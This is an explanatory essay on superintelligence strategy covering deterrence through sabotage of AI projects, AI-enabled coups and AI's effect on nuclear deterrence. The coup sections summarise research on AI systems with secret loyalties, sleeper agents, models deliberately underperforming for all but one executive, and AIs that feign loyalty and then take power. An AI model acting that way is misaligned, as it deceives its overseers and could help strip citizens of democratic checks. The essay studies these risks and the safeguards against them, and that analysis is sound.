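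Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can start with the spying they already do and add inspections later. They say security at most AI companies is so lax that a well-resourced country can get the information it wants. So the circular problem may not arise at first, though it could if the companies improved their security. Delaney notes that someone who wanted MAIM to succeed might therefore oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI companies. This fits badly with another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, because a weakness that lets Chinese spies in might let other people in too.

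### Would sabotage be enough?

A state might as well go ahead with its project despite the threat of sabotage, because if a rival does sabotage it, the state loses only what it would have lost by giving the project up. This may be the most damaging objection to the proposal. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised it soon after the proposal appeared, in a RAND commentary titled *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*.

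To see how much it matters, suppose that winning the race is worth 100 more to a state than not racing, while a project that fails because of sabotage leaves it 10 worse off. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, the state is better off not racing only if

10s > 100(1 − s), or s > 10/11

Sabotage would therefore have to work about 91% of the time to deter the state, or about 99% of the time if victory is worth 1,000. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a problem with relying on a decisive strategic advantage. A larger advantage gives a rival more reason to threaten sabotage, but it also gives the leader more reason to ignore the threat.

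Abecassis doubts that sabotage could be so reliable. Developers closely watch the training of a large model and can return to a saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. Computing hardware is also varied and spread among many operators, who could switch machines off before an attack reached all of them. In exercises he has taken part in, teams playing the United States and China often slowed each other's projects through sabotage, but he had not yet seen them stop one. Rehman and colleagues add that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and Mazarr repeats this point in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

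The exercises are a small sample, and Hendrycks and Khoja think real projects are more fragile. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to be put underground easily, and a powerful state could delay supplies of the best chips for months or years. Wildeford and Delaney reply in effect that developers could rebuild or move, and might learn to train models across many smaller sites. Hendrycks and Khoja seem to have the better argument about the near future, since moving or hardening a large project would take years. But a plan that depends on today's data centres being vulnerable could stop working just as AI systems became dangerous.

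If sabotage alone is too unreliable, the saboteur can threaten to do more damage. Abecassis uses the standard distinction between deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens enough harm that the action isn't worthwhile even if it succeeds. In the example above, if a failed project left the state worse off by 100 instead of 10, sabotage would need to work only half the time. The extra harm would have to come from attacks on other parts of the country, which are more likely to start a war. Punishment also works poorly against a state that expects to win, because a decisive strategic advantage might let it prevent any punishment.

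Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even if it failed to stop a determined rival. The rival would have to protect its project with money it could have spent on research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, such as fully automated AI research. If it rejected talks and inspections and kept building, other states would at least know what it intended. This is a fair reply to the claim that imperfect sabotage is useless, but these aims are much more modest than preventing anyone from attempting a monopoly. A government that has just learned its rival cannot be deterred may also be closer to war.

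### Sabotage that can itself be deterred

Wildeford and Delaney suggest that fear of retaliation could deter the saboteur. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's threat of sabotage would not be credible if its leaders preferred American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could strengthen this deterrent by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its data centres, while hardening them and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney don't recommend this outright, but they are not sure it is riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

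Hendrycks and Khoja use the nuclear threat to show that vague red lines can deter, but the same threat might also deter the sabotage that MAIM requires. Their escalation ladder helps, since a small, deniable cyberattack is less likely than a missile to bring a nuclear response. But small attacks are also the least likely to stop a project. The risk of misunderstanding grows towards the top of the ladder. Delaney notes that American commanders might be unable to tell whether a long-range Chinese missile aimed at a data centre carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead.

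Rehman and colleagues fear that this would lead each government to examine the other's AI programme with something close to paranoia, creating "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr argues that peace held during the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, since the other could always strike back. MAIM instead relies on first strikes to keep order. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that MAIM is built around pre-emption, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

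Hendrycks and Khoja reply more generally that the critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from racing to superintelligence. They argue that poor intelligence, sudden breakthroughs and fear of domination would push states towards attack even without a theory of deterrence, and that MAIM would at least give states agreed stages and a way to talk. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the same of a bid for total dominance and describe sabotage as self-defence.

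This is a strong reply if superintelligence would let one state dominate the rest, because there would then be no peaceful race for MAIM to disrupt. But if superintelligence would not give a state that much power, MAIM could lead governments to see an ordinary commercial data centre as a threat to their existence. Hendrycks and Khoja expect international norms to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms can change that much, but they could also change because officials had accepted a mistaken forecast.

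### Promising not to attack

Mazarr proposes an alternative that he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It has four parts:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would show restraint in how they used new AI capabilities.
- The United States would gather as much intelligence as possible about AI progress in China and elsewhere, and about accidents and misuse.
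- The United States would keep investing in AI so that it did not fall far behind.
- It would make its AI infrastructure and its society much harder to disrupt, by dispersing and defending data centres, improving cybersecurity and preparing people to manage when systems fail.

The last part is the most important. Mazarr wants to recreate the confidence that nuclear powers get from being able to retaliate after an attack. A government that knows it can survive a surprise has less need to act on a rumour. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

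MAIM and Resilient Equilibrium give opposite advice about data centres because they rest on different forecasts. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, with larger gains in some fields than in others. Discoveries would still need testing, and factories would still have to make the products. He therefore expects that no country would suddenly be able to disarm the others, and he worries more about a series of separate dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen.

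Hendrycks and Khoja think a race between heavily protected projects would cause panic. If they are right about the stakes, Resilient Equilibrium would remove the only check on a state that was about to dominate the world, and its rivals would have to rely on a promise it no longer needed to keep. If Mazarr is right, MAIM would have governments risk war to prevent something that was not going to happen. He recognises that leaders might believe in a sudden advantage even if none was coming, but he expects them to calm down as it becomes obvious that progress is gradual. This seems optimistic, since leaders may have to decide before that is clear.

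The two proposals also differ in what states would have to give up, which matters to anyone who wants to slow AI. Mazarr's plan would restrain attacks and the use of AI against other countries, but it would let both countries keep building AI. MAIM could slow AI, but only through fear of an attack. Abecassis would move the red lines much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which other countries can observe more easily. Sabotage could then stop a project while it was still far from superintelligence, but it would also delay some of AI's benefits. He compares MAIM with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal in *Time* magazine for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, countries would agree on the rule before anyone enforced it.

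Delaney's list of policies for people who favour MAIM includes making China more worried about a race to superintelligence and preparing war plans for halting a rival's project. Both would make an American or Chinese leader more cautious about racing, because they would make the other side more willing and able to attack. The belief in a decisive strategic advantage can restrain the leader only if the rival already thinks, because of that belief, that an attack might be worth the risk.

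Abecassis asks why governments are not already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects, apart from export controls. Some of this may be happening in secret. But Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. He also reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Governments that think this way have little reason to sabotage rivals, or to fear sabotage if they race.

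## How does the premise create a risk of coups?

If a country built superintelligence before its rivals could stop it, the people who controlled the system might be more powerful than any government, including their own. They could attempt an AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that relies on AI instead of human supporters. This risk would exist even if no foreign government intervened.

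### From foreign armies to domestic opponents

Someone would have to give orders to a superintelligence that could defeat a great power's armed forces. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be a small group, such as the leaders of one company, the head of a government project or part of the national security establishment. Those people would have the same advantage over the rest of the United States that the United States had over China. A successful coup would become far more likely, and liberal democracy would depend on their goodwill and competence.

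The argument is aimed at Americans who want to race in order to protect democracy. Aschenbrenner hopes that a victorious United States could rely on "the wisdom of the Framers", who wrote its constitution, to let people with very different values flourish. But the Framers protected liberty mainly by dividing power. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on constitutions for AGI, traces this idea to Polybius, a Greek scholar of the second century BC, who thought Rome was stable because its consuls, senate and popular assemblies could each check the others. Such checks work only while each branch is strong enough to resist the others. If one branch controlled a system that could defeat any coalition, the others couldn't stop it.

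The political scientist Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh develop this worry in *Bounding Power* (2024), an article about superintelligence and republicanism, the political tradition that seeks to limit despotic power in the public interest. Drawing on their work, Katzke and Futerman suggest that superintelligence would be so powerful that no constitutional limit on it would be believable. If so, the best available outcome might be "enlightened despotism", in which an absolute ruler happens to govern well. The only way to avoid this would be to build the limits into the system. Just as we want soldiers to refuse illegal orders, a superintelligence would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Choosing those principles is a political and legal problem as well as a technical one, and a race leaves little time to solve it in public.

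The atomic bomb shows that power abroad doesn't always bring power at home. While only the United States had the bomb, President Truman could threaten foreign cities with it. This gave him no more power over Congress, because nobody can run a country by threatening to destroy its own cities, and because he needed officers and aircrews to use the bomb. A weapon is useful to a plotter only if it works against domestic opponents and needs few people to operate it. An AI that could only find submarines might upset the nuclear balance and still be useless in a coup. Superintelligence would probably meet both conditions, since it would exceed people at nearly every cognitive task and could act by itself.

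### Why plotters have needed other people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group might seize power. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and the people behind them needed help. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Mature democracies rarely face even an attempted military coup, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

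Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, and each has a 90% chance of joining it and keeping quiet. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 do so is about 12%. If the plot needs only three officers, the chance is about 73%. Real officers don't decide independently, because they watch each other and many will go along with a coup that looks certain to succeed, so plotters try to create that impression. Even so, a leader who could replace most of the officers with machines would have far fewer people to persuade, and fewer who might expose the plot.

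The machines wouldn't have to replace the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep the rest of the armed forces from intervening, according to Forethought. Its report concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyberattack, which Forethought considered far beyond the systems of early 2025. Forethought identifies three developments that would make a coup more likely: AI workforces that are loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

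### Workforces that obey one leader

An institution that replaces its staff with AI has to decide whom the AI should obey. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government facing a dangerous rival buys robots to replace human soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first if they conflict. In some circumstances the robots will therefore carry out illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused, even if the officials who bought them never intended a coup.

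Even careful designers would find it hard to write the right rule. A president and a court might disagree about what the law required, and the AI might have too little information to judge. Commanders may also dislike a weapon that can overrule them.

A leader could also gain power gradually, without any robots. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. With cheap and obedient AI, a president could watch more people and enforce minor laws selectively against political opponents. Human officials sometimes refuse such orders or leak them to the press. Forethought adds that a government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies might care less about ordinary taxpayers, as governments with large oil revenues often do. The process could end in an executive coup, in which an elected leader removes the remaining checks on his power.

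Racing increases the risk of a coup mainly by speeding up deployment. Officials who are afraid of losing a war have a reason to deploy military AI before anyone has tested it properly. If a colleague warned them about coups, that danger would seem hypothetical next to a threat of war they saw as immediate. If they also accepted the premise of a decisive strategic advantage, they would believe that the country could lose its independence by delaying a few months, which would make careful testing very hard to justify.

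### Secret loyalties

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI company the most likely beneficiary, though a government official or a foreign state could also be responsible. The danger grows as AI takes over the work of building AI, because few human developers would be left to notice one generation of systems passing a hidden loyalty to the next. The loyalty could eventually reach systems that the armed forces rely on, and tests at the time of purchase might come too late to find it.

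Nobody appears to be close to this yet. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judge that current models lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their situation to scheme on anyone's behalf, but might acquire these in the near future. They also describe the defences, including methods for auditing models, as "significantly underdeveloped". Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them, but in 2025 Forethought called this kind of deception basic and easy to discover.

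Milder bias toward an AI's maker is easier to find. Finke and Casper (2026) report in *Corporate Loyalty* that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them. Playing down controversies is very different from planning to help a company take power, and it isn't evidence that any company has such a plan.

Whether a secret loyalty would succeed depends on how well some people can hide it and how well others can detect it. Forethought acknowledges that detection may improve as quickly as concealment. But a secret project would admit few outside auditors, and those auditors might have weaker AI than the project does. A very large lead would make auditing harder still, because nobody outside the project would fully understand its methods. The premise assumes a lead of about that size, so if the premise is true, independent auditors will be least able to check the system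 that most needs checking.

### Exclusive access

A small group could also gain an advantage from better access to superhuman AI advice on strategy, law and security, even without placing any AI in the army or the civil service. Rival groups could keep checking each other if everybody had the same advice, but Forethought expects access to narrow. Fewer companies will be able to afford the most advanced research, and the leader may get further ahead once AI speeds up its work. Within each company, fewer people will have access to the most dangerous capabilities. Researchers need powerful models to do their jobs today, but a company that automated its research might no longer need the researchers.

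There are often good reasons to restrict access. A company whose model was exceptionally good at cyberattacks might let only a small group of testers use those abilities in full, because releasing them to everyone would help criminals. This wouldn't suggest that anyone at the company was planning a coup, but it would leave a few people with abilities that everyone else, including most legislators, couldn't examine for themselves.

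The people who run AI companies have worried about this for years. In a 2017 memo, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, warned Elon Musk against a structure that would let him "become a dictator if you chose to" (Reason, 2026). They were arguing over who would control OpenAI, then a small laboratory with no system remotely capable of giving anyone that power.

Each of these dangers can lead to another. An executive whose AI researchers obeyed only him could have them give the next model a secret loyalty to him without telling any human colleague. That model could then deliberately perform worse for everyone else, giving him exclusive access to its full abilities. A head of state with better AI advisers than the legislature could use them to win political arguments over who should command military AI.

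### One project or several?

A government that wanted to win a race might merge its country's AI companies into one project, as the United States did with atomic research during the Second World War. Hadshar and Davidson consider this in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. Their best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They are very uncertain about this, but they think nobody should be confident that centralising would be good.

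Companies that compete for customers have to sell them good products, which spreads advanced AI through society. A single project would have less reason to share its best systems, and it would have no competitors with the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a commercial interest in exposing it. Hadshar and Davidson add that the president could work more closely with one project than with several, which would make the project and the government less independent of each other.

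The government could reduce the risk of a coup by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. However, these protections would last only as long as someone in power wanted them. A government project may suffer no penalty for abandoning a rule about sharing, unlike a company, which may go bankrupt if it stops serving its customers.

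The benefits of centralising AI development are less clear than they first appear. Centralising would end the race between Western companies, but regulation could slow that race too, and companies sometimes compete to look safer than their rivals. It would leave thieves fewer systems to attack and bring more government help in protecting them, but it would create a more valuable target.

Pooling all the West's chips might lengthen the American lead over China and leave more time for a pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might centralise too, or try to slow the Americans down, perhaps by blockading Taiwan. Hadshar and Davidson also suspect that pausing would be politically difficult for a project founded to beat China, even with a comfortable lead. That would undermine Aschenbrenner's plan, which depends on using the lead to make the technology safe.

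Centralisation is also a problem for anyone who wants to slow AI by treaty. Foreign inspectors could monitor one national project more easily than half a dozen companies with data centres all over the country. But if the treaty broke down, or allowed the project to continue at a slower pace, the single project would concentrate power in fewer hands than separate companies would.

### Coups without world domination

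There would still be a danger of a coup even if no country could gain a decisive strategic advantage over its rivals, because a plotter has to overcome only domestic opponents. If the United States and China stayed level in AI, neither could dominate the other, but one American company or official might still have much better AI than anyone else in the country. Forethought thinks the risk would be highest with a single leading project, and still serious if several companies had similar capabilities.

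A decisive strategic advantage would make a coup harder to reverse. Dictators usually have to worry about sanctions, foreign support for their opponents and, occasionally, invasion. A group that seized a country with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore all of these. It might also extend its rule abroad. Forethought warns that a successful coup in the leading country could give its organisers effective control of the rest of the world. Its paper *AGI and World Government* considers how the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice after a large enough intelligence explosion. The premise therefore probably raises the stakes of a coup even more than it raises the likelihood.

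Another objection is that a country can have an enormous advantage without any small group controlling it. The American armed forces are much stronger than those of most countries, but that strength is spread across many units, agencies and suppliers, and no general can direct them all against the government. AI might spread across many organizations in the same way. Katzke and Futerman could answer that they mean a different kind of advantage, since gradual diffusion would also let foreign rivals keep up.

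That reply works for a sudden advantage from a single system, but even then the technology doesn't determine how many people control the system. A government could require several officials from different institutions to approve its most important actions. In moving from foreign to domestic dominance, Katzke and Futerman therefore make an assumption about how people will organise the project. The assumption is reasonable for a secret race, but it may not hold.

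Spreading the technology very widely is also dangerous. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, governments, and free societies*, borrow the idea that free societies occupy a "narrow corridor" between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. AGI might push a country towards despotism by improving surveillance and control, or it might empower private groups until the state lost its legitimacy. Trying to prevent despotism by giving everybody the most powerful tools could make that loss of legitimacy more likely.

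The plotters might also lose control of their own AI. Forethought describes a coup that succeeds for a while, until AI systems that had only pretended to be loyal take power for themselves. Citizens would lose their democracy either way. This risk might deter cautious plotters, but only if they suspected that the AI was deceptive, and technical progress could remove the deterrent. An AI that reliably pursues the goals its makers choose could also pursue the goals of a few plotters, so researchers could solve the problem of controlling AI without reducing the risk of coups.

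### Could a slowdown concentrate power?

To enforce a slowdown, a government would need to know who had large numbers of advanced chips and how they used them, and it would need the power to stop them. If it used that power against private companies but exempted its own laboratories, it would create the single project that Hadshar and Davidson fear, and it could present the result as a safety measure.

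The risk is greater when the reason for slowing AI is national security, because responsibility for the slowdown would probably go to the same secretive institutions that would otherwise run the race. In *Locked Down*, Leicht warns that securitisation could put the most advanced AI in the hands of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He still wants governments to address the security risks, but with the work divided between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and outside organisations.

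The risk of a coup depends heavily on what the slowdown covers. The agreement that Katzke and Futerman propose would restrain governments as well as companies, which avoids the most obvious form of the problem. A real slowdown would also give people time to put protections in place before dangerous capabilities arrived. But an agency that could inspect every large data centre would have great power over the economy, and someone would have to make sure it didn't work for one party or one president.

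### Safeguards and wartime secrecy

Forethought recommends setting rules on how people may use AI, enforcing them with technical measures, and distributing power over the technology more widely. Some of these recommendations fit with a secret national project much better than others.

Rules on lawful use fit best. Under them, developers would train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties or get around a project's security. Governments would agree not to use AI for partisan purposes, and no individual would command enough military AI to stage a coup. A government could publish a rule that its autonomous weapons must refuse unlawful orders without revealing how the weapons work. The rules would slow military action in wartime, since an order that needs approval from several people takes longer to carry out.

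Someone would also have to interpret the rules. If the AI followed the intentions of the people who wrote them, those people would gain power over everyone else. If it always deferred to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. If it relied on its own reading of the text, a clever lawyer might find a loophole. Forethought has no complete solution, but suggests testing the AI and its rules against as many strange and controversial cases as possible before deployment. A government in a close race might not think it had time for this.

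Audits for secret loyalties conflict with secrecy more directly. A good auditor needs to see the model's internal workings, its training data and preferably the code behind it, which a government would most want to hide from China. The government could restrict the job to people with security clearances, but the officials who grant clearances can also keep out an auditor who asks awkward questions. Forethought prefers independent auditors and also wants legislators from all the major parties to be informed about AI capabilities.

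Using several suppliers of military AI is easier to reconcile with secrecy than with centralisation. Suppose each supplier has an independent 10% chance of delivering systems with a secret loyalty. With one supplier, there is a 10% chance that the whole force is affected. With three, the chance that all their systems are affected falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one supplier's are rises to about 27%. If a few battalions are sometimes enough for a coup, a third of the army might be too, unless the other suppliers' systems could stop it. The suppliers also have to be independent, because if all three used the same company's AI to design their systems, that company could compromise all of those systems.

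Sharing access conflicts most sharply with security, because each additional person with access might leak or steal the technology. Forethought's advice depends on the capability. It would widely share AI that is good at strategy, and give advanced cyber capabilities first to the people who defend critical systems. Employees and auditors would have access to AI that can do AI research, while military capabilities would stay restricted but be overseen by several government bodies. A capability can be shared with a few trusted groups that could check each other, rather than with one person or the public. This would prevent the worst outcome while weakening security much less than public access would.

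*The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) defends openness more boldly. It argues that the United States can beat China in AI research but not at centralising power, which an authoritarian state does more easily and with no political downside. It concludes that a democracy should compete by keeping power spread out. This is a good argument about what the United States would be defending, but it doesn't show how to stop spies, and even this essay accepts that nobody should give an unverified stranger AI that could help make a pathogen.

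Forethought admits that a leader determined to seize power could remove many of these safeguards, but still expects them to help. The leader would need another party's consent to remove some of them, such as the terms of a contract with an AI company, and many potential plotters might act only if they had an easy opportunity. War would make the safeguards easier to remove, because a leader could claim that almost any check on his power helps the enemy.

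The Manhattan Project offers some precedent for sharing power over a secret weapon. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which Forethought mentions as a model for international cooperation, the United States and Britain agreed to work together on the atomic bomb and not to use it against another country without each other's consent. Klaus Fuchs, one of the British scientists who then went to Los Alamos, passed the design of the bomb to the Soviet Union.

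## Could superintelligence overcome nuclear deterrence?

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, ending the United States' nuclear monopoly, the only one any country has had. Both superpowers later built forces that could survive a first strike, and neither has since been able to attack the other without risking its own cities. A superintelligence would have to remove that risk to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage over another great power.

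James Fearon, whose theory of war helps explain why a declining state might attack, doubts that AI will overcome nuclear deterrence. His 2025 essay "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a state can use them against an enemy's population without defeating its army first. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its bombs make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, in which size and strength mattered most. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about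 the outcome.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that a new weapon could be devastating without ending nuclear deterrence. They call the power to subdue rivals whose nuclear forces still work "subnuclear dominance". An AI cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's infrastructure might provide it. A "strategic monopoly" would go further and leave rivals at its holder's mercy. To gain one, an attacker would have to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before launch, stop them in flight or prevent anyone from firing them.

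### Finding submarines and launchers

Aschenbrenner claims in *Situational Awareness* that better sensors and analysis could locate even today's quietest submarines, as well as mobile missile launchers. He also imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones slipping into enemy territory to find and sabotage nuclear forces. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang likewise list a "transparent ocean" among the possible superweapons.

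Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined these claims in a *Foreign Affairs* article and an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours in March 2026. They think AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from many sources, which might include sonar, the magnetic disturbance around a steel hull, satellite radar images of a submarine's wake, and intercepted messages.

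But seawater blocks almost all electromagnetic radiation, including radar, so anyone searching for submarines has to rely mainly on sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other underwater. Countries can make their submarines harder to find by jamming sensors, using decoys that play recorded submarine noise, or keeping the submarines close to home, where friendly forces can protect them. Fearon mentions a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, out of reach of enemy navies.

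The Cold War is less reassuring. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy says this tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike. Even so, the Soviet Union took years to adapt, despite strong reasons to hurry.

Mobile launchers look more exposed. China shows many of them in parades, so an American developer would have plenty of pictures to train an image-recognition system on. Such a system could greatly reduce the area an attacker had to search and bomb. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2026), Horowitz points out that after finding a launcher, an attacker must still send its location to a weapon, and the launcher can move before the weapon arrives. China could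 also hang netting over roads, build decoys and make its launchers drive faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

These two searches would take very different amounts of time to prepare. To watch the oceans, the United States would need enormous numbers of sensors and underwater vehicles, some in waters that its rivals patrol. Horowitz thinks it would also need better batteries and smaller electronics, even to watch the narrow passages that Chinese submarines use. Factories would have to build all this, and China would probably notice. But an AI that was better at analysing existing satellite images could start work almost immediately, and China might never know.

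### Stopping the missiles

Aschenbrenner illustrates missile defence with an Iranian attack on Israel, in which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99% of about 300 drones and missiles. He expects superintelligence to improve on this, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The example also shows how demanding nuclear defence is, since a 99% interception rate would still let three of 300 nuclear missiles through.

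A missile defence of the United States would have to track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them within about half an hour. It would also have to tell real warheads from decoys. AI might distinguish them better than current software does, but its developers would need reliable data about the decoys, and an enemy could hide that data or falsify it during missile tests. Winter-Levy says the United States has been discussing a system that could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but certainly not Russia's.

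The attacker's main advantage is that a decoy usually costs less than an interceptor. Aschenbrenner's robot factories are a serious answer to this, because a country with an overwhelming industrial lead might build far more interceptors than its rival could build decoys. But it would first have to build the factories, and then the interceptors and radars, which would take years and be hard to hide. Its rival could use the time to build hypersonic missiles, which can change course in flight, or weapons that do not fly. Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, partly out of concern about American missile defences.

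### Preventing the order to fire

A cyberattack would need much less new hardware, so it best fits the idea of a sudden leap. Aschenbrenner thinks superhuman hacking might disable less advanced armed forces within months of the first superintelligence. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to interfere with nuclear command systems, and the hardest to assess.

A nuclear power can defend itself by keeping its most important equipment physically disconnected from outside networks (air-gapping). Fearon adds that commanders could use strong encryption together with printed tables of random codes. The United States has more than 150 systems for nuclear command and communication, and some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground.

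Malware can cross an air gap. Stuxnet is widely believed to have reached Iran's isolated centrifuges on USB drives. But it probably damaged only a small share of them, and an attacker who disabled a similar share of a country's nuclear weapons would face devastating retaliation from the rest.

Cutting leaders off from their forces might not prevent retaliation either. A British submarine carries a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may order the commander to fire back. Fearon notes that damage to communications would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before anyone repaired the system. A cyberattack might therefore be most useful for gaining time to attack with other weapons.

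### How many warheads would survive?

In *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimated that China had about 600 warheads and was producing more. An American strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave 30, each of which could devastate a large city.

If an attack has the same chance p of destroying each warhead, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that none of the 600 survives is p multiplied by itself 600 times. For an even chance of complete success:

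p^600 = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.9988

The attacker would need a 99.88% chance of destroying each warhead just to have an even chance of destroying them all. The results change quickly around this level:

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | almost zero |
| 99% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99.99% | 0.06 | 94% |

The more warheads a country has, the more reliably an attacker must destroy each one. Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* reports that China might have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. For an even chance of destroying all of 1,000 warheads, the attacker would need a 99.93% chance of destroying each one. China would still have only about a quarter as many warheads as Russia has now, which implies that Russia has roughly 4,000. To dominate the world,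 the United States would have to deal with Russia too, and an even chance of destroying all 4,000 warheads requires about a 99.98% chance for each.

The calculation leaves out several factors. China keeps some warheads in storage and can't fire them immediately, so an attacker would have longer to destroy them, provided it knew where they were. Other warheads are in silos, which satellites can see, though China might launch those missiles before the attack arrived. If an attack were certain to destroy 400 of the 600 warheads, a 50% chance of destroying all of the other 200 would require a 99.65% chance of destroying each one. Submarines also carry several warheads each, so those warheads would survive or be destroyed together.

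The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose each warhead has a 99% chance of being destroyed, but every part of the attack depends on the same software, so either all the warheads are destroyed or none are. The chance that no warhead survives is then 99% instead of 0.2%, but there is a 1% chance that all 600 survive. An attack that relied on a single AI system might carry this risk, and its planners would have to be very sure that the chance of total failure was no higher than 1%.

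Missile defence would also make the task easier. If a strike had a 99% chance of destroying each warhead and defences stopped 90% of the rest, each warhead would have a one in 1,000 chance of getting through. With about 600 warheads, the chance that none got through would be about 55%, even though neither the strike nor the defence was perfect.

It is a political question how many warheads could get through before the attack counted as a failure. Winter-Levy says most academics who study deterrence think destroying 90% of an arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10% would still be catastrophic. American policy has long put more weight on limiting the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader prepared to lose two cities could have a decisive strategic advantage with a much less capable AI than a leader who would accept no losses would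 need.

### A strike nobody can rehearse

Lalwani asks what an American president would do if officials said that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to trust the AI and thousands of pieces of equipment that had never worked together in a real attack. Fearon contrasts this with air traffic control, which is also complex but runs every day. Engineers could simulate a disarming strike, but the simulation would rest on assumptions about Chinese forces, and it would be hard to tell whether a superintelligence had made better assumptions or just more convincing ones.

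Malware has the same problem. To see whether it worked, the United States would have to try it on China's real command network, which could look like the start of a nuclear attack. A copy of the network would be only as accurate as American intelligence about it.

This argument is more convincing than most claims about particular sensors or missiles because it doesn't require anyone to guess how clever a superintelligence would be. It is weaker for capabilities that can be partly tested in advance. A navy that claimed to be tracking every Chinese submarine could check its predictions whenever one returned to port, and after two years without a mistake, a president might start to believe it. But nobody could check whether the tracking would still work in a crisis, when China was doing everything it could to hide its submarines.

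*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger 2025), an article for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, applies a similar argument to war in general. Germany's successful plan to defeat France in 1940 was a gamble, because French and British generals might have cut off the German army if they had recognised the plan sooner. Weisiger thinks an AGI could find the best available plan, but that plan would still be a gamble. An enemy can also choose unpredictably, and any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes an obvious target for the other. He finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike while nuclear weapons remain easier to hide than to find.

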